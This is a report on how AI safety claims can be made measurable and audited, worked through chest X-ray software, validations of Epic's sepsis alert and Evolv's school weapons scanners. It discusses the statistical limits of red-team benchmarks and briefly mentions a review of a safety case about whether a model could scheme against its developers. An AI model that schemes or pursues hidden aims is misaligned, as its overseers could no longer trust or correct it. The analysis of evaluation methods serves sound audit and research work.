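# Auditing the safety of AI systems: what can be measured, who measures it, and what buyers can verify

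## What it takes to make a safety claim measurable

Auditing an AI system means checking it, or the company behind it, against criteria fixed in advance. The practice comes from older industries. American carmakers, for example, publish fuel economy figures that the Environmental Protection Agency can audit, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) offers this arrangement as an analogy for AI. Buyers of AI systems seldom have a similar check. Hospitals, school districts and employers now buy software that makes judgements about patients, pupils and job applicants, and they mostly rely on the seller's word that it is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. How far measurement can replace the seller's word depends first on whether the seller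 has made a claim that a measurement could contradict.

### Rewriting a vendor's sentence

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital software that reads chest X-rays and raises an alert when it finds a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at that X-ray first. The vendor promises in its brochure, "Our system is safe and accurate." No observation could prove this claim false, because it doesn't specify what the software must do, for which patients, or how often.

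Making a safety claim measurable starts with a safety property, a statement about behaviour under stated conditions that evidence can show to be true or false. Calling X-ray software "accurate" does not distinguish between missing a collapsed lung and raising an alert over a healthy one. A miss is the more dangerous error here, so the property becomes "the software raises an alert on X-rays that show a collapsed lung". Someone must also decide when an X-ray counts as showing a collapsed lung. The hospital might require two radiologists to agree that it does.

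A measurable claim also specifies its operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, settings and surroundings it covers. The vendor may have tested its system only on adults standing in front of fixed machines, while the hospital also uses portable machines for children and bedridden patients. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as covering a system only "while operating within its defined scope". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records an example from participants in the US National Science Foundation workshop, who noted that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of someone who needs assistance.

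The property now needs a metric, the quantity that measures it, and a threshold, the value that counts as acceptable. A natural metric for missed cases is sensitivity, the share of real cases that trigger an alert. The choice of metric matters because a hospital sepsis alert can look strong on one metric and weak on another. Someone also has to choose the threshold, because the data do not determine it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) leaves the maximum tolerable error rate to the owner of the workflow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue, and mention a judgement that people find death by autonomous vehicle a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. Suppose the hospital sets its sensitivity threshold at 95%.

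Any test covers only a sample, so the hospital must also choose a confidence level, which is how sure it wants to be that the true sensitivity meets the threshold. At 95% confidence, the procedure would pass an inadequate product at most one time in twenty.

Last, the claim needs an expiry condition. AI products change often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. With that added, the vendor's sentence reads:

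> With 95% confidence, version 4 of the software raises an alert on at least 95% of frontal chest X-rays in which two radiologists agree that a lung has collapsed. This result covers adults X-rayed on the emergency department's fixed machines. It no longer applies if the vendor changes the model or its alert setting, or if the hospital changes its machines or its mix of patients.

This would make a poor advertisement, but a hospital could find out that it is false.

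### Who checks, and what they can see

Anyone who measures how the software behaves is running an evaluation, whether it is the vendor using its own pictures or the hospital using last year's archive. An audit is narrower because it requires a party independent of the vendor to check the product or the company systematically against stated criteria. The field uses the term more loosely. Cen and Alur recognise internal auditors, whom an organisation picks from its own staff; external auditors, whom it hires; and third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. An internal check may be competent, but any reason it gives the buyer to believe the claim comes from the seller.

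Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It is useful to check which of the two a certificate covers, because a certificate for a company's management procedures does not establish the sensitivity of its software. Buyers want assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, together with the evidence and argument that support it. When the seller supplies the evidence and argument, this is called vendor assurance.

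Much of the literature on AI audits falls short of the stricter definition. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a scoping review from August 2026, Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treat system integration (how a model works with other software, people and its surroundings) as central to an audit. Of the 58, 38 (65.5%) only propose or conceptualise an audit. The review reports that most of the audits lack an independent auditor, but gives no exact count. Only 26 documents (44.8%) use the word "auditor", nearly three quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Davis and colleagues compare these audits with aerospace certification, which requires external auditors, a traceable process under a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. They conclude that the AI audits look more like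 evaluations. Their searches date from November 2024 and favour academic databases, so the proportions describe a young literature better than current company practice.

What an auditor can find out also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. Intermediate arrangements, usually called grey-box, open up some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Cen and Alur compare the black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and the auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component.

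Some argue that black-box access to the finished model is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data or source code alone is not enough, because the same data and code can produce many models that behave differently, whereas an output from the finished model is evidence about that model. They concede that outputs reveal nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, worry more about false negatives, where a model has dangerous abilities that the test fails to bring out. They report that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get only black-box access. Bloomfield and Rushby are more critical still, and say that black-box methods deliver "very low confidence". Much of this disagreement depends on how rare the failure in question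 is.

### False alarms and the base rate

Specificity, the counterpart to sensitivity, is the share of healthy cases in which the software raises no alert. The share of alerts that are right also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases examined. If a vendor quotes 95% for both sensitivity and specificity, 95% of the alerts will not necessarily be right, though a buyer might reasonably suppose so.

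Take 10,000 X-rays, of which 1%, or 100, show a collapsed lung. The software catches 95 of these and misses 5. Of the 9,900 healthy pictures it wrongly flags 5%, which makes 495. The radiologists therefore receive 590 alerts, and 95 of them are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95/590, or about 16%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

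If the vendor had tested the same software on a collection in which half the pictures showed a collapsed lung, 95% of its alerts would have been correct. A buyer who reads a positive predictive value in a brochure therefore needs to know the base rate in the vendor's test and needs an estimate of the local base rate. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because software that never raised an alert would be correct on 99% of these 10,000 pictures.

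### What a test without failures proves

Vendors and developers like to report that a test found no failures at all. The result is informative, but less so than it sounds. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

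(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% |
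| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The hospital's claim allows a miss rate of 5%, so supporting it takes at least 59 confirmed collapsed lungs with none missed, or 93 with one missed. At a base rate of 1%, finding 59 cases means reviewing roughly 5,900 X-rays, which is laborious but feasible for a small hospital.

If the hospital had only 20 cases and the software caught them all, the verdict would depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. Twenty successes give no reason to reject a presumption that the software is adequate, but they are too few for the vendor to overturn a presumption that it is inadequate, since the miss rate could still be almost 14%. A contract or regulation that asks for "statistically significant" results without stating the presumption leaves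 open who has the burden of proof.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red teaming, the practice of attacking a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. AdvBench, a well-known public list of such prompts, has 520. A model that produced harm once in 100 prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of completing the list without giving a harmful answer, so the test works well for failures that common. A model that produced harm once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security firm, therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value, because they can certify the absence of frequent harms, but that they fall far short for rare ones.

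Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Test writers often generate many prompts from a few templates, and the answers then resemble one another. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1 among the answers, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones. Reports can also leave unclear what counts as one trial. The model card for Claude 2, an older language model from Anthropic, reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card does not report how many of these were harmful, even though users receive single responses.

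The trials must also resemble real use, because no sample size can make up for unrealistic trials. Kaur compared two public lists of attack prompts with 9,089 queries from actual users. The prompts on the lists were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covered only ordinary use, and real attackers may write prompts more like those on the lists.

Skilled attacks can partly replace large numbers of test prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to supply as much evidence, if the unsafe model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. These rates are illustrative, and a tester can estimate the 90% rate only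 by trying the campaign on a model known to be dangerous. Almost no laboratory publishes that figure. Also, if an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply, they count as a single trial.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system

Testing alone cannot show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a requirement for critical systems of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation meets such requirements because engineers can argue from their knowledge of how the software works, and because they consider how the whole aircraft behaves when a part fails.

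Bloomfield and Rushby apply to AI a view of safety from their decades of work on the assurance of critical systems. They define safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment. The hazards lie in that environment, so a component considered alone is neither safe nor unsafe. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from hazards missing from the requirements, and never from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the designers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor.

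Much AI testing leaves out the context in which a system is used. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses, without the interface, the users or the purpose. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) finds that the leading developers' safety frameworks are also limited to "the model and its perimeter". The most severe critics see almost no value in such tests. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls claims about a component without a context of use "merely technical artifice".

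Brundage and colleagues defend audits of developers because one general-purpose model may sit inside thousands of products, and when the developer fixes a fault, the fix reaches all of them. They add that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. They also warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of treating a test of one part as sufficient for judging the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot carry out a normal hazard analysis, because it does not know where the model will be used.

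An auditor who tests the X-ray software's model can state that version 4 misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs on a certain kind of X-ray. That finding is useful to every hospital with similar X-rays, but it doesn't establish whether any patient comes to harm. A missed alert delays the diagnosis by a few minutes in a hospital where radiologists read every X-ray within the hour, but it could kill a patient in one where X-rays without an alert wait until morning. An auditor who studies the whole system can tell these hospitals apart, but must examine staffing, working habits and back-up arrangements, and the conclusion applies to only one site.

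A model's outputs may change with the product it is built into. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's answers depend on how people access it and whether it can search the web, so tests run through a programming interface can miss how the finished product behaves.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for engineering the safe use of AI instead of pursuing "safe AI", with independent checks around a component that nobody fully understands. They acknowledge that checking the output of an AI system often takes another AI system. Someone then has to measure how often the checker fails, and whether it fails on the same cases as the system it checks. The system view seems right about what a buyer ultimately needs to know, but it still requires good measurements of models.

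### The safety case

Engineers use such measurements as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose this structured form. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask that each step of the argument be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim they support must also be true.

For the hospital, the top claim might be that the software never causes a patient with a collapsed lung to wait more than an hour for a radiologist. This claim would rest on the measured sensitivity, a staffing rule for images without an alert, and a duty on the vendor to announce new versions. The method also calls for defeaters, which are explicit doubts that the author must either refute or accept as remaining risk. One defeater here is that radiologists may stop hurrying to look at alerts if 84%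 of them are false, as calculated above. Patients could then wait too long even when the software detects their collapsed lungs.

A safety case can still mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, and the party that writes the case is usually the one that wants to deploy the system. Outsiders can challenge the argument only if they know what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developers. The reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

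## A hospital sepsis alert tested against its vendor's figures

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Treatment works best when it starts early, but early sepsis is hard to recognise, so hospitals buy software to detect it. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, is one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers have tested two versions of it, and their results for both can be compared with the vendor's figures.

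The model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, updated about every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Version 1, from 2018, is essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, with the same weights at every hospital. Version 2, from 2022, combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran version 2 and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

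### How outsiders test the model

External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period that its developer did not use. A hospital can test a sepsis alert this way without access to the model's inner workings, because its records already contain every score and what happened to the patient afterwards.

Most validations report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible alert thresholds and does not depend directly on the base rate of sepsis, so a hospital cannot work out from it how many of its alerts will be false.

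The result of a test can depend heavily on whose records the tester includes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States and found an AUROC of 0.89. But in 68% of those visits the emergency department sent the patient home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUROC was only 0.75, because septic patients are harder to tell from other sick people than from people well enough to go home.

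The tester also needs a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to the records, since no single test can diagnose sepsis. A common definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs that staff suspected an infection (they took a culture and gave antibiotics) and worsening organ function at around the same time.

A test of prediction has to exclude scores from after the onset of sepsis, because an alert about a patient who is already septic predicts nothing. Even scores from before onset can make a model look better than it is if doctors already suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect for version 1 on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met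 the definition of sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before staff had ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis. Such orders came before the formal onset in 85% of the sepsis cases. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them. The earliest scores were also based on less data, which may account for some of the drop.

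Finally, the tester picks an alert threshold, which determines sensitivity and the number of alerts. For version 1, Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic's information sheet for version 1 of its sepsis model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In June 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted only scores from before sepsis onset and found an AUROC of 0.63.

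At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 843 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if staff checked each patient only at the first alert, they would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. That announcement also describes the AUROC as the model "correctly sorting" patients 63% of the time, which MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported as classifying patients correctly. An AUROC of 0.63 means that the model ranks a septic patient above a non-septic one in 63 of 100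 pairs, compared with 50 by chance, not that it classifies 63% of patients correctly.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, calling its set-up hypothetical and its threshold low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients but not for ordinary doctors and nurses. The objection has some merit for the count of false alerts, but not for the AUROC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have missed more cases than the two thirds missed at 6. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range, and Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it.

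The Michigan researchers and Epic both cited the study's finding that the model had flagged 183 septic patients who did not receive timely antibiotics. The researchers considered this a small benefit because it was only 7% of all septic patients, while Epic saw 183 people whom staff might otherwise have missed. Neither reading is wrong. The model raised alerts in about 38 hospitalisations for each of these patients, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else the nurses would be doing.

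The more serious disagreement was over the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained version 1 on hospital billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Andrew Wong, first author of both the 2021 and 2026 studies, told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis. The Michigan researchers used federal surveillance criteria, or diagnosis codes backed by measured signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. Epic's range and Michigan's 0.63 therefore measure different things, and a buyer who saw only "AUROC 0.76 to 0.83" could not tell which one Epic had measured. Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model.

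Epic pointed to a preprint from University of Colorado Health, in which the model was more accurate than the early warning score those hospitals were using. But version 1 did badly in other tests. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across several hospitals, version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, so results from one hospital were a poor guide to how the model would perform at another.

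### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition for version 2, and Wong and colleagues used it in their validation, published in February 2026. The validation covered 227,091 hospital encounters (inpatient stays and emergency visits) at four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025, starting at each site when version 2 went live. All four had retrained the model on their own patients before then. To make the sites comparable, the researchers found the score for each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and calculated the other figures at that score.

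| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

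Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. Version 2 scored within that range at Oregon, above it at Emory and MetroHealth, and 0.01 below it at Michigan. It also outperformed version 1 at every site. On the same encounters, version 1's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the older model also performed respectably at at least one site.

Most alerts were still false. Michigan's positive predictive value follows from three other numbers, by the formula given earlier for the X-ray software. Sensitivity was 0.60, specificity 0.83 and incidence 4.1%:

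(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

In 1,000 encounters, 41 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them, along with 163 of the 959 who do not. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the model's positive predictive value was higher at MetroHealth because its specificity there was 0.96.

The counts in the 2021 study imply a specificity of about 83% for version 1, the same as for version 2 at Michigan in the table. At that specificity, version 1 detected 33% of sepsis cases and version 2 detected 60%. This suggests a large improvement, although the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The positive predictive value rose only from 12% to 13% because a smaller share of patients had sepsis in the later study.

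The thresholds varied even more than the AUROCs, so a hospital can find the right threshold only by using its own data. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have revealed the problem.

The study's figures may be somewhat generous. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model would have caught 60% of the remaining cases in time, or 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases. The alerts were also live. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of what makes a case count as Sepsis-3, so an alert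 could make a case more likely to be counted as sepsis. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the change, and the sites had used version 1 alerts before.

### One model, one population, three scores

The AUROCs in the table treat each encounter as a single case. But the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and staff have to respond to alerts as they come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) measured version 2 on the same patients both by encounter and by individual score. The study used 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The hospitals ran Epic's standard version without local retraining and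 hid the scores from staff, so no alert could influence treatment.

The researchers first gave each hospitalisation one score. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This patient-level method gave an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and there were six false alerts for each true one.

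For the prediction-level method, they went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

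Many hospitals temporarily mute repeat alerts so that staff get fewer interruptions. When the researchers simulated a rule that silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance.

An invented patient shows how this can happen. Suppose she becomes septic at 6 p.m., and her score passes 25 at 8 a.m. and stays there. At the patient level she counts as a success, because her highest score between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. is above the threshold. At the prediction level, the scores at 8 and 9 a.m. are false alarms, because sepsis is more than eight hours away, and those from 10 a.m. onwards are correct. With muting, the 8 a.m. alert blocks further alerts until 4 p.m. Her nurse gets one alert, which counts as false, and then none for the first six of the eight hours in which an alert would have counted as correct.

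The patient-level comparison is also easier because many patients without sepsis leave within hours, which gives them little opportunity to reach a high score. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The hourly comparison sets each patient only against others still in hospital at the same point in their stay, who tend to be sicker.

Tuttle and colleagues object to the patient-level method because it uses the outcome to choose which scores to count. Clinicians don't know at the bedside which eight hours come before onset. If a patient later becomes septic, the method ignores any false alerts outside that window. Sensitivity and specificity also cover different lengths of time, so in their view the AUROC "does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision problem". Part of this mismatch makes the model look worse, because a patient who stays for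 weeks without sepsis has many hours in which to reach a high score. That probably made little difference here, since the stays were short.

The prediction-level method has weaknesses, some of which the preprint acknowledges. Its result depends on the choice of two-hour and eight-hour windows. An alert nine hours before onset counts as an error, though a doctor might find it useful. The fall to 0.62 is also steeper than in other studies. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. One likely reason for the difference is that both studies tested locally retrained models, and another may be the hour-by-hour averaging at Tufts.

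The muted figure, 0.53, is the least reliable of the three. The simulation silenced the model after every alert, whereas staff often mute only the alerts they have judged false. The results also became unstable over the course of a stay. The figure is best taken as a warning about one muting rule. The Tufts result is still useful because it suggests that a badly chosen rule can make alerts less accurate. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts and note only that it cannot make them more accurate.

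All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.86 measures whether patients who develop sepsis reach higher scores at some point in their stay than patients who do not, which is what matters to a hospital if an alert puts a patient on a watch list once per stay. The 0.62 measures whether the score at a given moment separates patients who will become septic in the next eight hours from the others on the ward. This is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to interrupt her work for an alert. The 0.53 applies to the same nurse after the hospital has set up its muting. A vendor could honestly print 0.86 in a brochure, and a buyer could still get 24 false alerts for each true one.

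### Rival definitions of sepsis

When Epic moved to Sepsis-3, the vendor and the testers began measuring the same thing, which is probably part of why the figures for version 2 agree much better than those for version 1. But Sepsis-3 is not the only definition in official use. In an April 2026 study, Dutta and colleagues scored one locally trained copy of version 2 against three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters | AUROC | Average precision |
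|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the positive predictive value over the possible thresholds. The model separates septic patients from others best under SEP-1, but SEP-1 cases are so rare that more of the alerts are false. Its average precision is higher under Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train it. This study gives Epic's own AUROC range as 0.84 to 0.88 instead of 0.83 to 0.86. The difference is small, but a buyer who wants to hold a vendor to a number needs to know which document it comes from. Wong and colleagues got theirs from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at Epic.

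The study also gave version 2 the test that version 1 had failed badly at Michigan. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when only scores from before staff had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics were used, but it fell to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test, a common early step when a doctor suspects sepsis. These results indicate that version 2's predictions don't depend only on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis.

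Sepsis-3 counts a case only if staff eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it classifies a septic patient whom everybody overlooked as not having sepsis. If the model also missed this patient, its failure to alert counts as correct. More data would not fix this. Doctors would have to read individual records to find such cases, which is impractical for 200,000 encounters but feasible for a sample.

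None of these validations set out to measure whether the alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study of Epic's model that points to a benefit. The odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. The study compared the periods before and after the alerts were introduced and identified sepsis by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to notice and bill for milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the same number of people had died.

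### Whether a hospital can run the check itself

Epic tells hospitals to test the model locally. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), effectively a reply to the Michigan study, Epic says that predictive models need analysis and tuning to work properly in each setting, and that it offers every health system a "validation utility" for measuring the sepsis model on its own patients. A hospital that uses the utility should find out which definition of sepsis it applies and whether it counts patients or predictions.

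Most hospitals have enough data to test a sepsis alert. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 92 sepsis cases. At the Tufts rate of 3.3%, that means about 2,800 hospitalisations. The three Tufts hospitals had that many in a week, and a hospital with 20 a day would have them in under five months. The work is in extracting the records, coding a definition of sepsis and checking that the code finds the right patients. Dutta and colleagues checked their code by reading 35 records. Even so, the published validations come mostly from large or academic health systems with research staff, which are not typical buyers. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing their own validation, citing a survey of US hospitals that Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025.

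A hospital that cannot test a tool has to rely on what the vendor discloses, and US disclosure rules are about to loosen. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to show its users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, including sepsis alerts. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data behind it, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers have also had to apply risk management to these tools. They have had to inform users but have not had to publish anything.

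On October 26, 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes the disclosure requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the change as the elimination of AI "model cards". The rule's stated aim is to reduce the burden on developers and providers and to support innovation (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). It was published on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, with some amendments following on January 1, 2027.

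How much information buyers lose without the federal disclosure rule depends on the vendor. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that Epic said in 2021, well before the requirement existed, that customers could see the model's full formula, its inputs and its accuracy figures. Other vendors may be less forthcoming if disclosure is optional. A hospital in 2021 could not have learned from disclosure alone that version 1 would miss two thirds of its sepsis cases, but Epic's information sheet did give the Michigan researchers a definite figure to test. Without the rule, a hospital that wants such a figure will have to ask for it in the contract.

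## Weapons scanners sold to schools on an edited test report

A school can't check a weapons scanner against its own records, as a hospital can with a sepsis alert, because nobody learns that the scanner missed a knife if the pupil carrying it never takes it out. Buyers therefore depend on staged tests, in which people walk through the scanner with known weapons. The manufacturer of Evolv Express, a scanner that hundreds of American schools use, paid for the best-known test of it and helped to design the test and edit the report.

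### What Evolv promised, and to whom

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, markets its Express scanner as an AI-based replacement for metal detectors. People walk through without emptying their pockets, and software compares what they carry with stored "signatures" of weapons. Peter George, then chief executive, repeatedly said that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives", according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools*. At an investor conference in June 2022, he said that if someone carried a weapon through the system, "We won't miss it." Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage until that October.

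This is a measurable claim with a threshold of 100%, so one missed weapon refutes it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later said Evolv had also advertised that Express ignores harmless belongings, detects weapons more accurately than metal detectors, and cuts labour costs by 70%.

Schools made up half of Evolv's business. The FTC counted over 800 schools in 40 states with the scanners, generally on multi-year contracts. According to EFF, a digital rights group, a typical contract costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, about five times as much as traditional metal detectors. The district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on a system for 13 schools, and Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina spent about $16.5 million.

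Outsiders had little chance to check the claims. IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, usually buys products on the open market. But in a call transcribed by The Capitol Forum, it said that only Evolv supplied the scanners and that Evolv would not let it test them.

### How the test report came about

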